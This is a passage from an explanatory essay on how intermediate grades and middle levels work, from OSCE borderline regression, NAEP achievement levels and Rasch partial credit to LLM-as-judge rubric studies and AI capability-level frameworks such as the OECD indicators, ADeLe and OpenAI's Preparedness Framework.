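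The regression method also assumes that the ratings are equally spaced. If borderline counted as 2.5 in the example, halfway between its old value and a pass, the pass mark would rise from 10.9 to 12.1 and the borderline student with 12 points would fail. *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories* tested this by having examiners place typical students on a line from fail to excellent. They put a borderline pass about a third of the way along, rather than the quarter that equal spacing implies. The examiners' spacing raised pass marks slightly but changed very few overall results.

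Examiners still need to agree on what borderline means. If they all reserve it for fairly strong students, the pass mark will be too high at every station, and testing more students won't correct it. The Korean study therefore recommends the regression method only if examiners agree well enough on the criteria for borderline.

Some scales make this harder by giving the intermediate grade two meanings. The South African family medicine examination has a "borderline/not sure" rating, which can mean either partial skill or missing evidence, as in the example of the two Army companies. Only ratings of partial skill are useful for setting a pass mark.

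### When the public misreads a defined grade

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US students and reports how many reach each of three levels: Basic, Proficient and Advanced. Students who don't reach Basic form a fourth group, so Basic and Proficient are both intermediate levels. Each level has a description and a cut score.

Basic means partial mastery of the knowledge and skills that Proficient work requires. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets the levels, defines Proficient as competency over challenging subject matter, including the ability to apply it to real-world situations. The Campaign for Grade-Level Reading (2026) calls Proficient a relatively high benchmark.

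Many people nevertheless take Proficient to mean "at grade level". The US education secretary said at a congressional hearing in April 2023 that two-thirds of the nation's students were below grade level. Ravitch (2023), in *Tom Loveless*, calls this an egregious error and traces the same confusion through earlier debates.

*What Does NAEP Really Tell Us* (Ravitch, 2020) cites a 2018 report which estimates that fewer than 40% of fourth-graders in Finland and Singapore would reach Proficient in reading. If that estimate is right, Proficient is a demanding standard, and "below grade level" is a very poor description of students who miss it.

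The mistake also hides the difference between students at Basic and those below it. Suppose 33% of students reach Proficient and 63% reach at least Basic. Then 67% are below Proficient, but almost half of them have shown partial mastery. A report that gives only the 67% groups these students with those who didn't reach Basic.

Officials reply that the definition was always clear. NCES, the federal statistics agency that reports the results, notes beside its descriptions that Proficient doesn't mean meeting grade-level expectations, which states set with their own tests. The Governing Board has published an infographic making the same point.

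Lesley's *Open Letter to the National Assessment Governing Board* complains that members of Congress keep mistaking "proficient" for grade level, and says the Board must do much more to correct the error. It quotes the education writer Peter Greene, who blames part of the confusion on state tests, many of which use "proficient" for grade-level work. Parents see that meaning on their own children's reports, so a footnote is unlikely to overcome it, and a different word would probably help more.

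Some critics also object to the levels themselves. In Education Next's *The NAEP Proficiency Myth*, Tom Loveless argues that Proficient doesn't mean grade level. He also questions the validity of the levels, citing critical reviews by federal auditors and two national academies. Education Week reported in 2011 that Congress still required NAEP reports to describe the levels as on trial and to urge caution in interpreting them. Renaming Proficient would address its misreading as grade level but not the doubts about where its cut score should be.

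### Testing whether a middle grade does any work

When many people have been graded on several tasks, a statistical model can show how a middle grade works in practice. The best-known is the partial credit model from *A Rasch model for partial credit scoring* (Masters, 1982). It extends an earlier model by David Andrich so that each task can have its own number of grades and its own pattern of difficulty.

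The model compares each grade with the one just below it. For a person of ability θ,

log(P(grade *k*) / P(grade *k* − 1)) = θ − δ*ₖ*,

where δ*ₖ* is the difficulty of step *k*. If a person's ability equals a step's difficulty, the two grades are equally likely. Higher ability makes the higher grade more likely.

If a task has grades 0, 1 and 2 and step difficulties of −1 and 1, a person with an ability of 0 is *e*¹, or about 2.72, times as likely to get a 1 as a 0, and *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37, times as likely to get a 2 as a 1. The probabilities of the three grades are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2.72 : 1, and the probability of a 1 is 2.72/4.72, or about 0.58.

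If the difficulties are swapped, to 1 for the first step and −1 for the second, the ratio becomes 1 : 0.37 : 1 and the probability of the middle grade falls to 0.16.

| Ability | Probability of a 1, steps at −1 and 1 | Probability of a 1, steps at 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

With reversed steps, the middle grade is never the most likely grade, whatever a person's ability. It is more likely than a 0 only for people with an ability above 1 and more likely than a 2 only for people with an ability below −1, so nobody meets both conditions.

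Researchers disagree about whether this shows a faulty scale. *Ordered Categories, Disordered Thresholds* (2014) sets out both positions. Masters and others argue that reversed steps don't violate the model and only reflect a grade that examiners seldom use, and that such a grade can still be informative. Andrich argues that they reveal an anomaly in the data. Standard tests of model fit don't settle the matter, because data with reversed steps can pass them. *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy* (Adams, Wu and Wilson, 2012) likewise describes the dispute as one about how to assess fit.

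Part of the disagreement comes from what a step difficulty measures. It compares only two neighboring grades, so it isn't the ability a person needs to reach a grade. An alternative is the Rasch-Thurstone threshold, the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of getting at least that grade. These thresholds are always in order. Masters (1992), in *Rasch-Andrich Thresholds and Rasch-Thurstone Thresholds*, considers them the useful way to understand partial credit.

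In the example, the thresholds are at about −1.11 and 1.11 with the original steps, and at about −0.18 and 0.18 with the reversed steps. The middle grade still lies between the other two, but its range has shrunk from 2.2 units to less than 0.4.

A narrow middle grade can be useful. Around an ability of 0, a person's expected score rises twice as fast with the reversed steps, so the task is better at separating people just above average from people just below, though worse at separating people further out. If a task is close to all-or-nothing, reversed steps may describe it accurately.

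Masters therefore seems right that reversed steps alone don't prove a scale faulty, but Andrich's concern is a good reason to look at the performances. Suppose very few attempts at the reproduction task get a 1. The steps could then be reversed whether or not the middle grade works as intended. If agents with a 0 succeed on 30% of other tasks, those with a 1 on 45% and those with a 2 on 60%, the middle grade is rare but in the right place. If those with a 1 succeed on only 28%, something is probably wrong with the grade's definition or how graders apply it.

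A middle grade can be poorly defined even when the statistical model puts the steps between grades in the expected order. If graders give a 1 whenever they are unsure, as some IELTS examiners did with band 6, 1s will be common. The model may then estimate that the step from 0 to 1 is easy and the step from 1 to 2 is hard, even though many of the 1s reflect the graders' doubts rather than partial success.

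## How people and AI models use intermediate scores when grading AI answers

Many questions people ask AI systems have no single right answer, so evaluators write a rubric instead of using an answer key. The rubric lists the criteria, the possible grades for each and, ideally, a description of every grade. A person or a language model reads the question, the answer and the rubric, then picks a grade for each criterion. Software converts the grades into numbers, multiplies each by its criterion's weight and adds up the results.

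*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software for this kind of grading and a test set of 100 chatbot conversations. The test set's rubric has six criteria with a total weight of 43. Helpfulness has a weight of 8, and "moderately helpful", the third of its four grades, is worth 0.67, so that grade contributes 5.4 of the 43 points. An answer that earns the third of four grades for helpfulness, user satisfaction and specificity, and full marks for everything else, would score 82%. A more generous grader who gives the top grade on all six criteria would score it 100%.

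### Scores that the rubric didn't print

Graders sometimes invent intermediate scores. In the Korean essay study by Park and Han, three university students of Korean language and literature graded 30 essays, six by school students and 24 by four language models. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total, and each criterion had a few printed scores, such as 5, 3 and 1 for the appropriateness of the evidence. Two other criteria, the sufficiency and depth of the evidence, ran from 1 to 5, but the rubric described only the scores 1 and 5. Creative content was worth 10 for yes and 0 for no.

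The three readers gave 1,440 scores, and 47 of them (3.3%) fell between two printed scores. The rubric had no rule for interpreting these values. Park and Han don't list them by criterion, but the published averages narrow down which criteria they were for. None was for creative content, where every score above 0 was a 10. Some were for the sufficiency and depth of evidence, because no combination of 1s and 5s could produce most of the averages on those two criteria. One reader also gave an essay a 1 for creative wording, where the printed scores were 0, 5 and 10. Readers seem to have used intermediate scores where the scale allowed for degrees, but not on the yes-or-no question about content.

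Park and Han kept the 47 values as the readers had given them, but noted that this didn't make them valid points on the scale. They recalculated the results twice, once with each of these values moved down to the nearest printed score and once with each moved up.

| Essays by | Average total, as given | Values moved down | Values moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| School students | 53.4 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
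| Solar | 67.7 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| Llama3.1 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1 | 73.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

The order is the same in all three columns. Even with the students' values moved up and the models' values moved down, the students score about 12 points below the lowest model, so the main result doesn't depend on what the undefined scores mean.

The order of the models is a little less secure. Moving the values down for Qwen2 and up for GPT-4o puts Qwen2's average slightly below GPT-4o's, so the two could switch places if readers had meant different things by in-between scores for different models, which seems unlikely. The weights had a larger effect. When Park and Han weighted content, organization and expression equally, Solar moved ahead of Llama3.1.

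The readers' worst disagreements were unrelated to middle grades. For natural Korean phrasing, the rubric listed only 0 and 5. One reader gave all six GPT-4o essays a 0, and another gave all six a 5. The intraclass correlation for a single reader was .091 on this criterion and .185 on creative content, compared with .605 for the total. A descriptor for a middle grade would not have resolved the disagreement over phrasing, because the readers disagreed about what natural Korean is.

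### A model that rarely used the middle grades

A language model wrote Rao and Callison-Burch's 100 conversations together with their reference grades. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, then graded the conversations. On the four criteria with ordered grades (satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity), it matched the reference grade exactly 44.4% of the time on average and came within one grade 87.3% of the time.

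The second figure is weak evidence because the scale has only four grades, and giving every answer the third grade would have produced 84%.

Rao and Callison-Burch publish the full grid of grades for each criterion. The table below adds up the four grids, leaving out 19 cases where either the reference grade or the grader's grade for specificity was "not applicable".

| Reference grade | Model gave lowest | Model gave second | Model gave third | Model gave highest | Total |
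|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 61 |
| Second | 12 | 25 | 29 | 41 | 107 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 7 | 101 | 113 |
| Highest | 0 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Total | 54 | 44 | 41 | 242 | 381 |

The two middle grades make up 58% of the reference grades but only 22% of the model's. This difference is largely due to leniency, since the model gave the highest grade more than twice as often as the reference did and the lowest grade slightly less often. Rao and Callison-Burch instead describe it as clustering at the extremes of the scale.

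Leniency doesn't explain all of it, though. Of the answers with the second grade, the model gave 29 the third grade and 41 the highest. If it had simply been one grade too generous, most would have received the third. The model seems to have made little use of the third grade as a separate category.

As a result, the model could hardly tell good answers from excellent ones. It gave the highest grade to 98 of the 100 answers that deserved it and to 101 of the 113 that deserved the second-highest grade. A developer who improved a chatbot from good to excellent would see almost no change in its score on these criteria. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall scores were also too high by an average of 0.17. They still ranked the conversations much as the reference did, with a correlation of .81, because the model could usually recognize poor answers.

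An unclear boundary may be part of the cause, because the labels "moderately helpful" and "very helpful" don't by themselves define where the top grade begins. But a second, independent round of grading on 50 of the conversations agreed fairly well with the reference, with weighted kappas between .57 and .87 on these four criteria. This suggests that a careful grader could recognize the intended grades and that this model's leniency also contributed. Because a language model produced the reference grades, the comparison can't show how far the grader was from human judgment.

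Agreement with the reference also varied widely by model. In a separate run on 80 of the conversations and all six criteria, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference exactly on 60% of decisions, GPT-5.4-nano on 51% and Llama-3.1-8B on 19%. These are small or older models, and stronger ones may use the middle of a scale better. Model scores don't always cluster at the top of the scale, either. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier research in which a model's scores bunched on a single grade, such as 3 out of 5. Evaluators therefore need to check how often their own grader uses each grade.

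The model matched the reference 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against concluding from this that graders should avoid middle grades altogether, because their test set has only one such criterion and factual accuracy may be easier to judge than helpfulness.

Their results on chemistry answers support the warning. The model graded university students' answers on 27 yes-or-no criteria, and its agreement with human graders ranged from 16% to 97% across criteria. Agreement was lowest on whether a student had partially explained a relationship between two kinds of energy, where the model matched the human grader on only 5 of 32 answers. A full explanation was worth about two points and a partial one about one, so the yes-or-no criteria for full and partial explanations together worked as a three-grade scale.

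Rao and Callison-Burch report that the model gave credit for partial explanations that the human grader had rejected. The highest total any student received equals the sum of all the criteria except the partial one, which suggests that human graders never credited the same answer with both a full and a partial explanation. The model graded each criterion separately, so it may also have counted full explanations as partial ones. In either case, the boundaries of the middle grade were unclear, even though the scale officially had no middle grade.

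### The length of the scale

If models use middle grades badly, a shorter scale might help. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models grade the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came equally from six benchmarks, which covered sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers.

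| Scale | Agreement between human and model averages (intraclass correlation) | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | .853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | .805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | .840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that people and models agree best on a 0–5 scale, but the differences are small and don't follow the length of the scale, since 0–100 did nearly as well as 0–5. On the individual benchmarks, which had only 25 items each, agreement was highest with 0–5 on four, 0–10 on chatbot answers and 0–100 on sentence similarity. They also reran two of the models at four randomness settings, and 0–5 came first or tied for first in six of the eight comparisons. All eight used the same human grades, so the result could differ with another group of people.

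Graders in the experiment could use decimals on every scale, so someone grading from 0 to 5 could give a 3.7. Because the 0–5 scale didn't limit graders to six grades, the results don't show that a scale with fewer grades works better.

There is stronger evidence that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable. When grading chatbot answers, for example, a model's 3 out of 5 is not the same judgment as its 6 out of 10. Li and colleagues had models grade the full benchmarks on all three scales, then converted the scores to a common range. Each model's scores agreed closely across scales on moral choices, with an average intraclass correlation of .958. On chatbot answers the average was only .740, and for the weakest model it was .479.

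Most of the instructions in this study described no points between the ends of the scale, yet agreement varied widely. Sentence similarity and summaries were both scored from 0 to 5 with no descriptions of the middle scores, but agreement was .905 for sentence similarity and .582 for summaries. The instructions for chatbot answers divided the scale into five labeled bands, from "poor" to "excellent", but agreement was only .517, the lowest of the six. The type of task evidently affected agreement more than the labels did.

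Part of that variation comes from how the intraclass correlation is calculated. People and models differed by an average of 8.5% of the scale on chatbot answers, less than the 10.2% on sentence similarity. If the chatbot answers were mostly of similar quality, even small disagreements would produce a low correlation. A low correlation on an open-ended task therefore doesn't necessarily mean that graders gave very different scores.

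### Rewriting the grading instructions

Vague descriptors can be nearly as unhelpful as missing ones. In one set of instructions for rating a story's complexity from 1 to 5, a 3 means the story "lacks depth in certain areas" and a 4 means it has "minor areas lacking depth". In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to improve instructions like these by working backward from grades people had already given.

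A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, first graded each item 16 times. For each item, the researchers kept the first piece of reasoning that ended in the same grade as the human one. The idea is that such reasoning is more likely to resemble human reasoning, although a model can also reach the right grade for the wrong reasons. Another model then turned the collected reasoning into step-by-step instructions and a new descriptor for every grade. Under the new descriptors, a story gets a 2 if it has few elements and they are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected.

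Four language models graded eight kinds of judgment with the old and new instructions. Their average rank correlation with human grades (Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical) rose from .316 to .361, or to .341 when the reasoning came from a different model. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement among the four models, also rose from .580 to .621 with the better version.

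With the new instructions, the models' grades for how engaging a story was correlated more with human grades (.380, up from .303) but agreed less with each other (.810, down from .883). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old instructions had led the models to share a bias. If so, this is another case of graders agreeing by habit on a standard that differs from the human one.

On three of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues also tested the new descriptors and the new step-by-step instructions separately. The table shows the rank correlation with human grades.

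| Task | Old version | New descriptors only | New steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story engagement | .303 | .380 | .372 | .380 |
| Correctness of chatbot answers | .354 | .359 | .374 | .370 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | .166 | .185 | .168 | .188 |

New descriptors alone gave a clear improvement for stories, a small one for summaries and almost none for chatbot answers. They also reduced the average squared error on all three tasks, for example from 2.04 to 1.70 for stories. Consistent leniency affects the squared error but not the correlation.

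This experiment rewrote the descriptors for the lowest and highest grades as well as the middle ones, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the middle. Yamauchi and colleagues tested the middle descriptors more directly by removing only those, and the models' correlation with human grades didn't suffer. The two results are compatible. A generic descriptor may add little that a model couldn't infer from the ends of the scale, so removing it makes little difference, while a descriptor based on how people actually graded adds new information.

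Zhang and colleagues' results may not extend to the hardest cases. For the stories, summaries and translations, they dropped items whose human grades had a standard deviation above 1. Some of those were probably borderline answers, where an unclear boundary matters most.

More elaborate methods can also make grading worse. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of using a model as a grader on four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered persuasive essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to make models produce harmful content. Giving the model a single rubric worked best. It reduced average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with baseline automatic graders, and in several cases it was at least as accurate as a small group of non-experts.

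Breaking the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than the simpler approaches. Two methods for automatically improving the instructions also did poorly, and Dev and colleagues found that these methods often added noise or fitted the grader too closely to artificial practice data. Zhang and colleagues started from real human grades, which may explain why their rewriting helped. RAND compared whole methods, so its error figures don't show how much of the difference came from middle grades. But its results suggest that evaluators should test a longer or more structured rubric against expert grades before assuming it is better.

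### What example answers change

Including graded examples in the grader's instructions made little difference in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests. Removing three examples lowered exact agreement by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, and raised it by 2.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each version once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Examples had a much larger effect in a study of physics essays, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* by Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026). Five human markers and five language models graded sets of five short essays, some by students and some by AI, giving each set a mark out of 100 in steps of 5. The models first graded without guidance, then with the guidance the human markers had used. In a third version, they also saw five example sets with their average human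 marks, chosen to range from near the bottom of the human range to near the top. The comparison of the three versions used the other 55 sets.

| Graders | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | .09 |
| Models, with guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −.04 |
| Models, with guidance and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | .03 |
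| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | .05 |

The last two columns compare the models' combined mark with the human markers' average, and one human marker with another.

The examples brought the models' average mark close to the human average and cut their error by about three-quarters. But the models still didn't rank the essays as people did. No model had a rank correlation clearly different from zero in any version.

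This can happen because the examples show a model which marks are normal. The models learned that most marks fall in the 60s, and giving nearly every essay a mark in that range produces small errors without any judgment of quality. The human marks had a standard deviation of 6.1, so the average of five unrelated marks would have a standard deviation of only about 2.7. A grader who gave every set of essays a 66 would probably have been off by about 2 marks, a smaller error than the models made with the examples.

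The human markers hardly agreed on a ranking either. Two markers grading the same essay differed by 6.8 on average, almost as much as two marks picked at random from all the human scores, which would differ by about 6.9. The human averages may therefore contain almost no reliable ranking for a model to match. The study shows that a low error is poor evidence of good grading, but it doesn't show that the models were worse than people at ranking these essays.

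Another part of the study confirms that models closely follow the material they receive. On 1,151 shorter physics questions, the models' combined mark was off by 12.7% of the available marks when they had no solution and by 8.3% when they had the correct one. The error rose to 31.6% when Yeadon and colleagues gave them a deliberately wrong solution. An example answer with a badly chosen grade could mislead a model in the same way.

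In the same study, models ranked plots much as the human markers did, even though the scale's middle scores were undefined. Three human markers and three models graded 1,400 scientific plots from 0 to 5. The instructions described a 5 as a correct and clear plot with sensible axes, units and labels, and a 0 as a blank, irrelevant or unreadable one. They didn't describe the scores in between, and there were no graded examples. The models' rank correlations with the human marks were between .84 and .91.

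Plots have visible features that graders can check, such as missing labels. The plots also differed far more in quality than the essays did. AI-made sets of plots averaged 41 points out of 70 and students' sets averaged 64, while essays by AI and by students both averaged about 66 out of 100. Graders can easily rank work that differs this much in quality, even if they disagree about the exact boundary between a 3 and a 4.

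The exact marks were less consistent than the rankings. Pairs of human markers differed by 2.4 to 5.2 points on the 70-point total. Gemini 3 Pro's average error of 4.2 points was within that range, but Claude Opus 4.5 was off by 6.6 and GPT-5.2 by 7.1. Differences of that size could decide whether a student near a pass mark passes.

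## Middle levels on scales that rate whole AI systems

A level for a whole AI system summarizes hundreds or thousands of separate results. Whoever assigns it must decide how to combine those results and where each level begins. Systems that are strong on some tasks and weak on others often get a middle level, and the method of combining results can move them up or down by several levels.

Consider an invented system that has attempted 50 science problems and 50 problems about people's intentions at each of five levels of difficulty.

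| Difficulty | Science problems solved | Social problems solved | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 26% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 6% | 38% |
| 5 | 4% | 0% | 2% |

### Expert judgment in the OECD indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas, including language, problem solving and creativity. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 covers all aspects of the corresponding human ability. Levels 2 to 4 each have a descriptor.

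The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales, and that 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Experts assign the levels using test results, or their own judgment where no results exist. They look for the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. Each level is supposed to cover all aspects of the ability up to that point.

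For problem solving, level 3 systems "can handle problems described in everyday language" and also excel at tasks such as identifying emotions or intentions. The invented system clearly meets the first part but not the second. But the descriptor ends by giving science word problems as an example of what some level 3 systems can solve and social problems as an example for "other" level 3 systems. The invented system is therefore a 3 if one type is enough, but not if a level has to cover all aspects of problem solving.

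The OECD faced the same difficulty with real systems. It rated large language models at level 3 for working with problems in ordinary language but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problems they could handle. It kept the two ratings separate, which is more informative than a single rating of 2.

For social interaction, it did give single levels. ChatGPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, both got a 2, but their strengths were so different that the score doesn't help anyone choose between them. ChatGPT had a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems.

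The levels also describe the general state of the art, so a particular system may lack some of the abilities. The OECD rates current AI at level 3 for creativity, the level for surprising outputs, and cites the game-playing system AlphaZero. But it notes that most generative systems, such as language models, struggle to surprise. A reader who applied the 3 to an ordinary chatbot would overestimate it.

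The OECD's account of its method gives no figure for how often experts working separately chose the same level, so the reliability of the ratings is unclear. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a 3 in one area may be a much higher standard than a 3 in another.

The OECD calls the indicators a beta version and planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. The experts' original ratings date from November 2024, so they are a poor guide to current systems even if they were all correct at the time.

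### Levels from success rates

Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, recommends a more mechanical method in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. Evaluators run tests at several difficulty levels, repeat each test, and plot the success rate at each level. The curve usually starts with an easy range where the system nearly always succeeds, then enters "a challenging middle zone where performance drops off", and ends in a range where the system almost always fails. The system's level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, for example 10%.

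The method needs no descriptor for a middle level, because the tests at that difficulty define it. Two evaluators with the same results and the same required success rate should get the same answer. But they still need to judge how difficult each test is and choose the required success rate, which can greatly affect the answer. The next table shows the highest difficulty at which the invented system meets each of three possible success rates.

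| Required success rate | Science level | Social level | Level if all problems are pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 | 1 |

When the problems are pooled, the same results can justify level 1, 3 or 4. At 50%, the pooled level is 3, even though the system is at level 4 on science problems and level 2 on social problems. Irregular avoids this by measuring one capability at a time.

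A low requirement makes sense for security because an attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A hospital that needs correct answers every time should care more about the 90% row. The OECD's "robust and reliable" performance also sounds closer to 90% than to 10%, so the two methods could give the same system very different levels.

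Irregular doesn't say how to round when the curve crosses the line at a point between two difficulty levels, as it does for the invented system at 10%. Chance can also move a system across the line. A system with a true success rate of 5% at some difficulty has about a 26% chance of succeeding on at least two of 20 independent attempts, which would make it appear to meet a 10% requirement. With 200 attempts, its chance of reaching 10% is below 1%.

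Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information but argues that decisions often require one. It reports no figures on how well its levels predict performance elsewhere or how often different teams would assign the same level.

To assess a risk, Irregular checks whether a system has every capability that a particular type of attack requires. Suppose an attack requires level 3 in both finding software flaws and deceiving people. A system that scores 4 in the first and 2 in the second averages 3 but can't carry out the attack. It might still pose the risk if a different combination of capabilities would also be enough.

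### ADeLe's levels for tasks and abilities

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") grades tasks by how much they demand of a system, then infers the system's abilities from its results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics for these demands, which include logical reasoning and knowledge of a science. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with a description and three example questions for every level. The middle of the scale consists of "values 1-4 representing increasing demand levels of the capability".

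For example, a puzzle about which groups A to E overlap might be rated 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions. Zhou and colleagues treat its agreement with human annotators as evidence that the rubrics are clear.

They then plot how often a system succeeds at each level of demand and estimate a separate score for each ability. Suppose the difficulty levels in the invented example were ADeLe levels for reasoning and for understanding minds, and each score marks the point where the system succeeds half the time. Drawing straight lines between the results gives about 4.3 for reasoning and 2.3 for understanding minds. Evaluators don't have to round either score to a whole level or combine the two into one level.

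The separate scores matter for predicting whether a system will succeed at a task. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability (2.25) is well above the average demand (1.25), but it will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4.

ADeLe also separates hard questions from long ones. Suppose a system gets simple additions right 95% of the time. If each question requires ten correct additions, the system will get only about 60% of the questions right. It would look mediocre at arithmetic even though each addition was easy. ADeLe puts difficulty that comes from length on a separate scale, called volume.

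The ADeLe Team used AUROC to measure how well a prediction model based on the demand levels can tell which questions 15 language models will get right. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC ranged from 0.775 to 0.882 on new questions from familiar tasks and from 0.732 to 0.851 on unfamiliar tasks. The average fell only from about 0.82 to 0.80, which is good evidence that the demand levels capture something general.

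These figures are weaker evidence for what any single ability score means. The prediction model uses all the demands together and learns from each language model's past results, so the figures don't show that a reasoning score of 3 predicts much by itself. AUROC, like a rank correlation, doesn't detect predictions that are consistently too high or too low. Some points on the published curves are based on more than 4,000 questions, while others are based on one.

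The ADeLe Team also compared what 14 existing benchmarks claim to measure with what they do measure, and found no overlap for nine of them. The criteria were demanding, since a benchmark counted as measuring an ability only if it had enough questions across the levels of that ability. Still, a middling score on a "reasoning" benchmark may partly reflect missing knowledge, and any system level that relies on that benchmark will have the same flaw.

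This is one reason the ADeLe Team prefers its approach to the OECD's, in which experts assign the levels without building ability profiles from experimental results. The team considers the OECD scales simpler and a useful complement, especially for policymakers. ADeLe's published profiles cover older models, and the team notes that much more powerful models have appeared since.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

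*Levels of AGI* (2023), an earlier proposal by Google DeepMind researchers, tried to define its middle levels by comparison with people. The levels describe progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. A "Competent" system had to reach "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults", and the next two levels required the 90th and 99th percentiles.

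To apply these boundaries, someone has to choose the adults and give them the same tasks as the AI. Suppose the invented system outperforms 95% of skilled adults on science problems but only 20% on social ones. It reaches the second of these levels on science but not "Competent" on social problems. Its general level depends on how many kinds of task have to meet the standard, which the proposal left open.

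The OECD cites the proposal's top level, which requires outperforming all humans, as an example of a definition that is too abstract and hard to measure. In March 2026 Google DeepMind released another framework, which the ADeLe Team groups with recent proposals that describe AI by a profile of several abilities. The percentiles may still be useful for a single, well-defined task, where evaluators can find a suitable group of people to compare with the AI.

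### What happened to OpenAI's "medium"

OpenAI uses levels to decide which models it can release. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) in four categories. For persuasion, medium meant that a model's content was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an average news article.

*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* explains that a model's overall level was its highest in any category. This is almost the reverse of the OECD's requirement that a level cover all aspects of an ability. For the invented system's levels at a 50% success rate, OpenAI's rule would give 4 and the OECD's would give 2. Taking the highest level makes sense for rating danger, because being bad at persuasion doesn't make a model less useful for a cyberattack.

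Under the first framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, so the boundary between low and medium did not affect whether a release was allowed. A medium score after safeguards could mean either that the model had limited abilities or that it had dangerous ones and good safeguards.

Version 2 dropped both low and medium. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says these levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is plausible for the line between them, but the upper limit of medium had been central to the release rule. Version 2 still has a boundary there, with a new definition of where High begins.

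The change did remove some information. A move from low to medium didn't restrict a release, but outsiders could learn from it that a capability was growing. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already risen to medium on persuasion, a category that version 2 also dropped.

Fortune (2025) contrasts OpenAI's old rule against releasing any model above medium risk with its new willingness to consider releasing "high risk" models if it takes appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assesses capabilities and safeguards in separate reports, which removes the ambiguity in the old medium score.

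High is now effectively the middle level, between Critical and everything below High. For AI self-improvement, a model is rated High if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The invented system might qualify on technical skill but be a poor assistant because it often misunderstands what people want, and the descriptor doesn't specify how to weigh that skill against the misunderstandings.

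Preset scores on automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. The group can request further tests, and consulting independent experts is optional. The company's leadership makes the final decisions about safeguards and release.

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra is an example of what the company does when the evidence falls between two levels. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out Critical capabilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused many research workloads related to Astra or cybersecurity until they could meet a tougher security standard. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*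 placed the model at Critical.

OpenAI therefore acted on the possibility of the higher level before settling the rating. It also made clear that the rating was unsettled because of missing evidence rather than partial skill, which a label such as "nearly Critical" would have obscured.

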